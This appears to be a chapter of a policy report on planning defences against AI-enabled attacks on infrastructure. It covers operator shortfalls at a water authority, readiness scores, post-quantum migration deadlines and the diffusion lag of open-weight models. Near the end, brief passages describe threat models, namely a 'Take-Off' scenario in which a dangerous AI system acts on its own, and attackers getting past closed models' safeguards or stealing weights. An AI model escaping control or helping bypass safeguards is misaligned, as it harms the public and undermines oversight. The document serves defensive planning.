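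This form of target works better for services to the public. The Texan target for water is to restore service to 50,000 customers within 24 hours of an incident, and the council estimates that it would now take 36 hours. Another target is to provide food and water for 10,000 people within six hours and to continue for seven days. The duration matters because a week of deliveries is much harder than a single delivery of bottled water.

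The region's cyber-security target is much weaker. It requires the authorities to review their cyber incident plans for three facilities every three years. The region has no such plans, so writing some would be progress. But it could meet the target without being able to restore water after an attack.

The council's form also defines a target as what the region "reasonably expects to achieve in the next 3-5 years". This makes the target a forecast of the region's own progress, which may be well below what a disaster would require. A community that expects little can set a low target and report no gap. Planners who want to know what a scenario requires have to derive the figure from the scenario before asking how much of it they can manage.

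New technologies pose a further difficulty. *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* (Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues, 2024), a review by the research organisation RAND, found that FEMA's process was not designed to anticipate events unlike those of the past. FEMA staff told the reviewers that many jurisdictions supply well-grounded data but a significant proportion guess at theirs or even manipulate them. A target of 24 hours might be sensible for a storm, when neighbouring utilities can lend crews. If an AI-run campaign also hit the neighbours, they would need their own crews, and meeting the same target would require far more local staff.

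### From a target to a number of people

The water authority's target could be to operate all 40 sites by hand within 12 hours of the control system failing. The 12 hours start at the failure, so they include any delay in the alarm. The target should also specify how long manual operation has to last.

Assume that each site needs two operators on duty and that a day has three shifts of eight hours. The requirement, using these illustrative figures, is then

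40 sites × 2 operators × 3 shifts = 240 operators.

Only 80 of the 240 people have to be in place by the twelfth hour, so the speed of the first response depends on where those 80 live and how quickly they can travel. The other 160 keep the sites running afterwards. The total allows for no illness or days off, which is tolerable for a weekend but not for a month. The authority would have to train more than 240 people to be sure of having that many available.

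The calculation also shows which assumptions are worth checking. If one operator could safely run a site alone, the requirement would fall to 120. An inexpensive trial at a few sites could settle whether that is safe, and would probably be more useful than another month of debate about when the attack might become possible.

### Looking beyond equipment

Money for preparedness often goes to equipment, which is easy to specify and count. Planners use checklists so that they consider everything else too. The Pentagon's list, DOTMLPF-P, covers doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy.

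| Element | What the water authority might need |
|---|---|
| Doctrine | A standard method for running a site by hand |
| Organisation | A control room that can direct 40 crews at once |
| Training | Practice on the authority's own pumps, including at night |
| Materiel | Hand-operated valves, radios, and gauges that work without the network |
| Leadership and education | Managers who know when to stop trusting the screens |
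| Personnel | 240 operators |
| Facilities | Lighting, heating and safe access at each site |
| Policy | The power to disconnect a site and to call in off-duty staff |

Emergency managers use a shorter list, POETE, which stands for planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. It gives exercises their own heading, which is useful because an untested plan may not work. But it has no heading for policy, so someone using it could forget to ask whether the duty manager may legally disconnect a site.

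Policy is easy to neglect, even in defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the assessments done by 2009 had handled it badly, largely because analysts assumed that policy could not change. They suggest that in the Iranian case, planners who saw no way to make a raid succeed could have proposed pressuring Iran to release the hostages, for example with a naval blockade. They also describe the fighter patrols over major American cities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A modern fighter is far more capable than it needs to be to stop an airliner, and with more time planners would probably have preferred measures such as better passenger screening and armoured cockpit doors.

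The market for AI tools shows why buying equipment is often not enough. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,179 AI products, from 717 companies, that might help emergency managers. Most of the products require IT staff, a steady supply of data and a continuous internet connection, all of which a disaster can disrupt. One in five works only with another product, and 68% of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help. A water authority that bought such a tool to detect attacks might find it useless during one, unless it had also arranged for staff and a backup connection.

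A checklist helps only if people think about each heading. The Central Texas Council of Governments estimated that restoring water would take 36 hours, against a target of 24. To explain the gap, it listed plans and mutual-aid agreements that need updating, and entered "N/A" for organisation, equipment, training and exercises. Although updating these documents might conceivably save 12 hours, the council gave the same target and estimate for wastewater, communications and electricity, which suggests that nobody worked out the four services separately.

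### Disguised solutions and impossible requests

Even after these steps, a planner may call a product a need. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of the Crusader, a self-propelled howitzer that the Pentagon cancelled in 2002. They would replace "We need the Crusader" with a need for survivable, responsive and precise fire in high volume, and add the scenario, the year and the existing plans that would fail without such fire. These details make it harder for a sponsor to write a need that only one howitzer meets. When the Pentagon's leaders looked at the need behind the Crusader, they decided that a combination of other systems already met it.

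The Pentagon has replaced the process that the guide was written for, but it still starts from a problem. The new process took effect on 15 January 2026 and focuses on solving "Joint Operational Problems", according to MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, slides from a military health research symposium. The Office of the Secretary of War has also ordered a new board to match money to a ranked list of such problems.

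Planners can also ask for something that nobody can supply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that in 1939 the US Army's air force could have stated a need for a 2,000-pound bomb that landed within 10 metres of its target in any weather, but this would have been pointless because no technology of the time could have produced one. The Joint Chiefs call such a statement a "plea for a miracle" and want rough estimates of cost, schedule and feasibility to temper every need. In a study of advanced AI, the equivalent might be a demand for software that stops every attack before it starts.

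This advice is harder to follow when the technology changes quickly. By the end of the century, satellite-guided bombs could do roughly what the 1939 request described, and AI may make some defensive tools practical in much less time. Planners also risk lowering a requirement until it looks affordable, as in the Texan definition of a target, so that the gap disappears from the record.

The water authority can avoid this by keeping 240 operators as its requirement for the present plan, even if it cannot afford them, and then looking for a plan that needs fewer. Some sites might be able to run unattended with a mechanical float valve, which opens and closes as the water level changes and has no computer to attack. Each site converted would reduce the requirement by six operators.

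## Measuring what institutions can do now

The water authority needs 240 operators, and its training register lists 90. The gap may be larger than 150, because the register shows only who once completed a course. Some of those people may have forgotten the procedure or moved two hours away, and nobody knows how many would answer a call in the middle of the night. Before planners can calculate the gap, they have to decide what counts as evidence that a person can do the job.

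### What different evidence can prove

The research organisation CNA describes its assessment methods in *Capability Assessment*. They include questionnaires, workshops, resource models, and observation of exercises and real incidents. CNA also advises matching the method to the requirement. If the requirement has a measure, assessors should find out how the institution performs on it. The water authority's measure is the number of people running sites by hand within a set time, so counting certificates is a poor match.

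| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and legal powers | Someone has thought about the task, and staff may lawfully do it | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Staff and budgets | The people and money exist | Whether the people are competent, nearby and free |
| Self-assessment | What the people who do the work believe | Whether they are right |
| Expert grading | How the institution compares with accepted good practice | How it would perform on the day |
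| Performance data | What the institution did in past events | How it would cope with a worse or different one |
| Unannounced drills | What staff can do without time to prepare | Whether they could keep it up for weeks |

Documents are stronger evidence that a capacity is missing than that it exists. If an authority's duty manager has no legal power to disconnect a site, the authority has a gap however skilled its operators are, and a lawyer can establish this in an hour. A written power is much weaker evidence that the authority can act, because the manager may never have used it and may hesitate.

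Counts of equipment can mislead in the same way. Any inventory of Maui's emergency equipment would have listed its sirens as a means of warning the public. The island's emergency management agency did not sound the sirens in August 2023, when wildfires burned more than 2,200 buildings on Maui. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024) explains that the sirens in Lahaina mainly warn of tsunamis and tell people to move to higher ground. Officials feared that the sound would send residents towards the fire.

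A real event is much stronger evidence, but it may be smaller than the one in the scenario. The Central Texas Council of Governments wants its region to be able to run a joint response for 10 days. Wildfires, severe storms and a hospital explosion have tested the region, but none required a response that long, and the council rates its current capability at seven days.

Drills let an institution choose which event to test. They work best without notice, because a manager who knows the date can put the best crew on shift and charge the radios. Drills also cost money. They carry some risk at a working plant, so the authority would need a supervisor at each site to stop the exercise if the water level fell too far.

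Suppose that the water authority calls all 90 trained operators one night without warning. Within six hours of the call, 60% of them are running a site by hand. The limit is six hours because, in the earlier example, slow detection and a slow decision used up the other half of the 12 hours. So 54 operators count, and the gap is

240 − 54 = 186 operators, not 150.

These figures are illustrative. At two operators per site, 54 people could run only 27 of the 40 sites, and only until the end of the first shift. The count excludes the 36 who failed, though some of them might have been useful on a later shift. The authority could add those who turned up for a later shift in a longer drill.

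One drill is also a small sample. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the outcome of an exercise may depend more on who took part than on their side's capabilities. If each operator's success were independent of the others', the standard error of the 60% would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 90), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% range would be 50% to 70%, or 45 to 63 operators, which gives a gap of 177 to 195. The real uncertainty is larger, since one closed road can delay a dozen people at once, but the drill would have to be very unrepresentative for the true gap to be 150.

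### How American communities record their readiness

In the yearly Stakeholder Preparedness Review, a community rewrites the standard sentence from its target with the figures it could achieve now, then lists the causes of any gap under the five POETE headings. The 2025 review by the Central Texas Council of Governments includes these entries.

| Task | Target | Estimate of current capacity | Evidence the council mentions |
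|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the public | 100,000 people within 20 minutes | 30,000 people within 15 minutes | Recent training on the notification system |
| Accept responders' credentials from 45 organisations | Within 15 minutes | Within six hours | The badge-making machine broke and is too old to repair |
| Shelter 1,250 people | Within six hours | Within 12 hours | A hospital explosion that tested this on a small scale |
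| Recover, identify and store 50 bodies | Within one week | Within one week | No exercise and no real event |

The form works fairly well for warnings, because it shows both that messages would go out faster than the target requires and that they would miss 70,000 people. The council entered "N/A" for equipment and organisation. It wants to update a plan, train the staff who send the messages, use the system in exercises, and tell the region that the system exists.

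The entry on deaths is much less convincing. The council reports that local officials "feel this target is being met", but two lines earlier it says that nobody has exercised the plan. Under equipment, it lists a need for refrigerated trailers or portable morgue units, although the target includes temporary storage. By contrast, its estimate for fighting structure fires has some support from frequent wildfires in several counties. Both estimates repeat their targets, so someone who read only the estimates could not tell which one had been tested.

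FEMA combines the reviews into a national summary. For 2023, communities reported that they could meet on average 59% of their targets for mass care, which covers shelter, food, water and temporary housing. More than 60% of them reported gaps in organisation, equipment, training and exercises for both sheltering and relocating people. They attributed these gaps to shortages of temporary housing and supplies such as cots, staff turnover, and too little in-person training. The three targets with the lowest achievement nationally were long-term housing, restoring natural and cultural resources, and reopening businesses. These also had the lowest confidence ratings, so the estimates for some of the largest reported gaps may be the least reliable.

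An average like 59% is hard to interpret because a community can raise its score by lowering its own target. Riecker (2025) writes in a blog post, also titled *2024 National Preparedness Report*, that the achievement figures are often the most subjective part of the process and "sometimes smoke and mirrors".

The figures were also more than a year old when FEMA (2025) released them on 14 January 2025, because the data ended in December 2023. The report's scope is a more basic problem for a study of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. It excludes the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so the national figures would not cover the water authority's own preparedness.

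### Red, amber and green

Many institutions would use a simpler method of assessing themselves, in which a group of managers fills in a colour-coded chart. The Joint Chiefs of Staff often saw this method in the first years of the Pentagon's capabilities-based assessments. Analysts made a matrix of weapons systems against military tasks. A group then graded how much each system contributed to each task, usually in red, amber or green, and the pattern of colours was supposed to show whether the forces were adequate.

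The guide argues that such a chart cannot answer the questions that matter. Before the raid to capture people from an enemy camp, for example, commanders would want to know how many of their own people might die, how likely the enemy is to learn of the raid and scatter, and how likely the raiders are to catch anyone. The answers depend on how fast both sides can move, how easily each can detect the other, and how well they fight on that ground, but the chart's colours don't measure any of these.

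The Joint Chiefs link the popularity of group scoring to the Pentagon's attempt to plan without scenarios, which left only opinion to measure. The torpedo scores that the guide calls "junk science" date from that period.

Colour ratings can also hide how likely a whole plan is to fail. Suppose that managers at the water authority rate all five tasks in the response green, and that green means an 85% chance of success. If every task has to succeed and the tasks are independent, the chance that the whole response works is 0.85 to the power of 5, or about 44%, so the plan will probably fail even though every task is green. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. When half the group votes red and half votes green, the chart shows amber, as it would if everyone had voted amber.

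The guide still allows expert opinion because some questions can't be answered with physics. For example, one plan might need bases in a single, mildly uncooperative country, and another might need bases in four friendly ones. Nobody can measure which plan would use up more diplomatic goodwill, so experts have to judge.

Its own case study even used a colour chart. In August and September 2006, a Pentagon team had about 30 days to assess biometrics, the use of fingerprints, faces and irises to identify people. The team asked military commands what they needed and sorted the replies into red, amber and green. This helped at first, because the colours showed that the worst problems lay in matching and sharing the data rather than in collecting it, so the team spent less time on collection.

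The chart's colours were useful for sorting the replies quickly, but they did not show which of the 18 problem areas mattered most. One heading, "reliability", had also meant different things to different respondents. After the team renamed it "data confidence", the commands insisted that it came before everything else, since a fast match against bad records is useless. The team had to regroup and rank the gaps several more times before it could recommend about $300 million of spending, which the requirements council endorsed.

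For quick studies, the Joint Chiefs prefer a clear written argument to scores or red-yellow-green charts. Adding numbers to a qualitative argument tends to obscure it, and senior readers who notice may suspect they are being misled.

### Asking experts for probabilities

The guide's alternative still uses a group of experts, but asks each of them to estimate the probability that each task in the sequence will succeed, a judgment that could prove wrong. Wide disagreement about a task is a reason for the analyst to examine it more closely.

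The water authority could use this method for the steps before the call to the operators, where its drill began. In a real attack, staff would first have to notice the false readings, work out that many sites were affected, and order manual operation, all within the other six hours. The table gives illustrative estimates for these steps. Each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the analyst can multiply the estimates.

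| Task | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate | Chance that the call goes out in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the false readings | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.41 to 0.46 |
| Work out that many sites are affected | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.49 |
| Order manual operation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.22 to 0.65 |

The middle estimates give a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 43%. The last column shows how that chance changes when the analyst moves one task from its lowest to its highest estimate and leaves the others in the middle. The experts' disagreement about noticing the false readings hardly affects the result, so they don't need to settle it. Their disagreement about the order affects it a great deal. Some may think that the duty manager would act at once, and others that the manager would first try to reach the chief executive. The authority could learn more by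 testing a few duty managers at night than by holding another workshop.

An expert's probability estimate is still an opinion, but unlike a colour rating, it can be contradicted by a drill. If an expert estimates a 0.9 probability that a duty manager will give the order in time, and three out of four managers take too long in a drill, the estimate looks too high.

Planners should also consider who supplied each figure. The Joint Chiefs warn that organisations may submit data "adjusted" to suit their interests, and tell the study team to inspect everything it receives. At the water authority, the department that wants money for more operators has a reason to give low estimates, while the department that runs the monitoring software has a reason to give high ones. Planners should avoid sending everyone a huge questionnaire, which provoked "outright rebellion" in a few cases when some early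 Pentagon teams tried it. The guide recommends taking as much data as possible from existing joint studies, which other organisations have already had a chance to challenge.

### Why the capacity falls short

A number such as 186 does not explain what to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask study teams to sort each gap by its cause:

- A **proficiency** gap means that the institution cannot do the task in the conditions of the scenario.
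- A **sufficiency** gap means that it can do the task, but cannot bring enough people or equipment to it, because it has too few or has committed them elsewhere.
- A **policy** gap means that it has what it needs, but rules or other constraints prevent it from using them.

Most of the water authority's gap is one of sufficiency. Its plan needs 240 operators and it has trained only 90, which leaves it 150 short. Another 36 are on the register but were not running a site in time, and the authority needs to find out why. Operators who reached a site but could not free a stiff valve have a proficiency problem, and practice would help. If others stayed at home because their contracts do not oblige them to answer a call at night, that is a policy problem that more training would not fix.

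A utility counting the operators available in an emergency can easily overlook their commitments elsewhere. An operator may also be a volunteer firefighter or be on a neighbouring utility's emergency list. Each organisation's count would be correct, but in an attack on the whole region, both would need the same person at once. Planners can find such cases only by comparing lists, which utilities have little reason to do in normal times.

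An institution can be proficient under some conditions and not others. Maui's sirens could warn people about a tsunami but could not signal that the danger was a fire. The water authority's operators might likewise do well in a summer drill but badly on the scenario's icy winter night, when valves freeze and the roads are slow.

One gap can also hide another. If the rules have always forbidden staff to disconnect a site, nobody has practised doing it. Changing the rule would close the policy gap but probably reveal a proficiency gap, so the authority should repeat the drill after each change.

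### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Few readiness scores are ever tested by the event they were designed for, but the Global Health Security Index was tested almost immediately. It was published in October 2019, after more than two years of preparation and at about the time the COVID-19 pandemic began. It scored countries on their prevention of biological threats, detection and reporting, rapid response, health system strength, compliance with international norms, and overall vulnerability. If the scores measured readiness well, countries with higher scores should have lost a smaller share of their people to COVID-19.

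An early test of the index, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), compared countries' scores with how quickly they detected and responded to COVID-19 and with their deaths from it. It also tested the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts and national officials grade a country's health defences. Neither score correlated with either outcome. Several other teams found that countries rated as better prepared had done worse. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* (2022) notes that most published attempts to check the index found it had failed its first real test. The paper's own analysis, however, attributed much of the puzzle to oversimplified statistics and misclassified COVID-19 deaths.

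The relationship between countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index and their pandemic deaths depends partly on when researchers measure it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between scores and deaths per person in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (r = −0.55), as the makers of the index would have expected. The virus may have reached countries with higher scores earlier, through travel, and those countries may then have coped better. They may also have vaccinated faster in 2021. A correlation among a small group of European countries cannot separate these explanations.

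Comparing countries by reported COVID-19 deaths per person puts well-prepared countries at a disadvantage for two reasons. Countries with poor laboratories and incomplete death records miss many COVID-19 deaths, so they seem to have done better than countries that detect more of theirs. Countries with low preparedness scores also tend to be poorer and younger, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old.

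A 2024 reanalysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, corrected for both problems. It compared countries 100 and 300 days after each one's first reported case and controlled for their pre-pandemic income. The table gives the results at 300 days. Each ratio applies to a 10% difference on the index, and a ratio below 1 means countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

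| Deaths used in the comparison | Death rate ratio | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both corrections, a 10% higher score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower. The association was stronger at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84 (range 0.75 to 0.95).

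The reanalysis gives the better estimate because both corrections address known faults in the raw figures, but it still falls well short of vindicating the index. At 300 days, the top of its range is close to "no effect", and the range overlaps with the one for reported deaths. The researchers also chose their corrections after the early results were known, which was unavoidable by then. And comparisons between countries cannot prove that the preparations themselves saved lives, since countries that prepare well may differ in other ways, such as public trust in government.

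The index also had limits as a predictor. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* compares the 2021 edition with deaths above the normal number from 2020 to 2024, and treats the scores as a measure of baseline capacity. The scores do not capture how a government's response changed during the pandemic. For example, a country might have had excellent laboratories but a leader who ignored their results. The water authority's register has the same limitation, because it would count a trained operator even if the duty manager never called them.

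Anyone who scores countries or companies on readiness for dangerous AI will meet the same problems, probably in a worse form. Regulators that require companies to report AI incidents will record more of them, and utilities with good monitoring will find more intrusions. If researchers later test the scores against reported incidents, the best-prepared institutions could again appear the least prepared. The makers of a score should therefore decide in advance which outcome would count as success, when to measure it, and how to correct for differences in reporting.

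Researchers will have less evidence for testing AI-readiness scores than they had for pandemic-preparedness scores. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, which gave them many comparable cases. AI-readiness scores do not seem to have had a similar test, and a serious AI incident might affect only one company or power grid. Until such a test comes, a high score mainly shows that an institution has the features the score's designers expected to help.

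The strongest result in the reanalysis came from a narrower measure, the detection part of the Joint External Evaluation, where the death rate ratio was 0.73, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86. A single result for one disease is weak evidence, but it is a reason to measure performance on particular tasks, such as how long a utility takes to notice false sensor readings, rather than give a whole country one score.

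## Comparing the time needed to prepare with the time available

The water authority is short of 186 operators. If attackers will not have the technology for five years, the authority can recruit and train them in time. If attackers will have it next spring, the authority also needs a way to cover the months before the operators are ready. The size of a gap doesn't determine how long it takes to close. Training 186 people might take two years, while a one-line change to the law allowing the duty manager to disconnect a site might take three if the legislature is busy.

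### The shortfall formula

Planners can compare the two periods with a subtraction, counting from the day of the decision:

shortfall = lead time − (time until the first system has the future capability + diffusion lag)

The lead time covers approval and funding as well as the work itself, so estimating it from the length of a training course gives too low a figure. The diffusion lag is the further delay before attackers can get something equivalent.

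Suppose the authority needs 24 months to close its gap. Its planners have also revised the date range in their capability statement after seeing recent test results. They now expect the first AI system that could disrupt all 40 sites in 12 months, and wide availability six months later. With these illustrative figures, the shortfall is

24 − (12 + 6) = 6 months.

A negative result means there is time to spare. If it took three months to add a night call-out clause to the operators' contracts, the result would be −15, and the authority could wait up to 15 months before starting. For the operators, the latest safe starting date passed six months ago.

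The authority should still train them, because attackers will have the technology for years afterwards. But it also needs a stopgap for the six months in between, or a remedy that takes less time.

If the authority took no decision until someone had demonstrated the first system, it would lose the 12 months and have only the 6-month diffusion lag left to prepare. The shortfall would then grow to 24 − 6 = 18 months.

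### When the arrival date is uncertain

The planners can't be sure when attackers will have the technology, so they might assign a 50% probability to 18 months and 25% each to 9 months and 36 months.

| Attackers have the technology after | Probability | Months the authority is late | Contribution to the expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25% | 15 | 3.75 |
| 18 months | 50% | 6 | 3.00 |
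| 36 months | 25% | 0 | 0 |

The authority has a 75% chance of being late, and its expected shortfall is 6.75 months.

Averaging the arrival dates first would give 20.25 months, and a shortfall of only 3.75 months. This shortfall is too low because it lets finishing a year early in one scenario offset the 15 months that customers go without protection in another, even though the early finish doesn't help those customers.

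Each month that the authority delays its decision puts it a further month behind in the first two rows of the table, which adds 0.75 months to the expected shortfall. A six-month argument about whether the right date is 9 or 18 months away would raise the expected shortfall from 6.75 to 11.25 months.

### Mosca's inequality

Encryption is a harder case, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it years later. Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, or prove who sent a message, without already sharing a secret. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A large quantum computer could solve the most widely used ones, so engineers are moving to post-quantum cryptography, based on problems they believe neither kind of computer can solve in a useful time.

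Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that this migration has to finish before such a computer exists, and sooner still for data that must remain confidential for a long time. The rule that now carries Mosca's name is that there is a problem if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to migrate, and z is the number of years until someone can break the encryption. Without x, this is the shortfall formula, with y as the lead time and z as the time until attackers have the technology.

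Suppose, for illustration, that the water authority needs four years to migrate and that attackers will be able to break its current encryption eight years from now.

| Data | x | y | z | x + y − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans of the control network | 10 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Customers' bank details | 3 | 4 | 8 | −1 |
| Commands to a pump | 0 | 4 | 8 | −4 |

Only the network plans are at risk. A copy sent on the last day before migration has to stay secret until year 14, but attackers can read it from year 8, so it is exposed for six years. Some exposure is already unavoidable, because a copy sent today has to stay secret until year 10 and will be exposed for two years even if the authority migrates tomorrow.

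Pump commands do not need to stay secret for long, but they do need digital signatures, which prove that a command or software update is genuine. Signatures are at risk only once attackers can forge them, so x is zero. But y can be long, because a pump controller that cannot accept a new method of checking signatures stays exposed until someone replaces it, and industrial controllers can remain in service for decades.

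### How the encryption deadlines moved

A 2022 national security memorandum set the US government's original target of 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). In January 2025, President Biden told agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography "as soon as practicable". President Trump withdrew that instruction in June 2025, as Livesay reported in *Trump administration revises post-quantum cryptography taskings in new cyber EO* (2025).

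A year later the government was acting with more urgency. Google had already set itself a 2029 deadline, in March 2026, for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Its *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* cites progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and new estimates of the quantum computer an attacker would need. The digital-rights group EFF attributes the new urgency to two papers that together were a big advance. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order Trump signed on 22 June, requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. National security systems follow a separate timetable.

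All of these dates rested on forecasts about quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use, and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found long-standing mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards.

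Both companies had planned to finish their own migration several years from now but have moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027. By comparison, Trump's order gives the government's standards agency until the end of 2027 to complete a pilot project.

British officials were calmer. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The NCSC kept its timetable, which calls for organisations to migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that some people may have thought those dates were optional, but that they are not.

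The companies and the NCSC may be weighing different dangers. An AI company holds secrets that foreign intelligence services badly want, and it can update most of its own software. Outsiders cannot check either judgement while the methods stay secret, but the companies know what they found and chose to spend a great deal of effort on moving early.

### An arrival date can jump

Before December, the water authority could have estimated z by following the progress of quantum hardware, but the new discoveries came from AI systems working on mathematics. Whitehouse declined to tell reporters whether the threat involved quantum computers, so nobody outside a small group knows how far z has fallen. If it fell from eight years to three in the authority's example, the time needed would exceed the time available by 11 years for the network plans, four for the bank details and one for the pump commands.

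Some warning came earlier in 2026, when Anthropic reported that its researchers, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, but a planner who had listed "AI improves on the best human attacks" as a sign to watch for would have had a reason to start work before December.

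Anthropic also gave planners a reason to doubt the replacements when, on 30 November, it published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company sees no practical break but is "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto presented the NSA's advisory as a response to this paper, but the NCSC and the joint statement have since made clear that the advisory and the paper are separate matters.

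An institution that migrates to one new algorithm could therefore have to migrate again. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to plan for this as part of the migration. In an agile system, engineers can replace an algorithm without replacing the equipment. In Mosca's terms, agility reduces y for every future discovery, including those nobody has forecast, so it is worth having even if all the estimates of z are wrong.

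Utilities will probably find this harder than most. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, largely because companies update browsers and phones automatically. A water plant's controllers don't get automatic updates. The NSA advises listing every public-key algorithm in use and deciding what to do about equipment that can't be patched, so the authority would need to inventory 40 sites before starting any migration.

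### Diffusion lag and the adaptation buffer

For attacks that depend on a capable AI model, the time available also includes the diffusion lag between the leading models and widely available ones. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

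Toner argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. Governments can perhaps keep track of the few organisations at the frontier, but keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, away from everyone hostile would require them to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

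Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models' parameters and building in safeguards. Toner accepts these measures as ways to gain time but objects to relying on them indefinitely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* similarly argues that controlling access depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences across society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work on adapting to AI alongside efforts to control what it can do.

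Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. If delayed access made every arrival date in the water authority's table six months later, the authority's chance of being late would fall from 75% to 25%, and its expected shortfall would fall from 6.75 months to 2.25. The authority can get the same effect itself by cutting its lead time from 24 months to 18.

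OpenAI took the first route with its Astra model in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company judged that the model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and at first gave only trusted testers access to its most powerful cyber functions.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Critical infrastructure could also be very hard to change. Toner is much less hopeful about loss of control. In the authority's Take-Off scenario, the first dangerous system might be dangerous on its own, without spreading to attackers. In that case, the diffusion lag would be zero and the shortfall would be 24 − 12 = 12 months.

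### How far open-weight models trail

The usual estimate of the diffusion lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model had equalled it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

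Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI found that the general lag averaged four months in the first part of 2026, but its *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cyber tests in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months.

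The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which raises a model's score without making it more useful to an attacker. The lag on private tests may therefore be the better guide.

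The authority's assumed lag of six months falls within both cyber estimates. A three-month lag would leave it nine months short, and a ten-month lag would leave it two months short. The authority would fall short under every published figure, so its planners can choose one and proceed.

Estimates of the lag need a more carefully chosen starting point. Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, but points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The cryptographic weaknesses were found using models that nobody outside the companies could use. Counting from the private model gives a longer buffer, but a utility can use only the time left after someone informs it. The NCSC learned of the weaknesses from its American partner through classified channels, whereas a regional water authority would have learned of them from the news.

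Instead of waiting for an open-weight model, attackers may get past a closed model's safeguards or steal the model, which would shorten the lag. If they do use an open-weight model, they may need months to build working tools around it, which would lengthen the lag.

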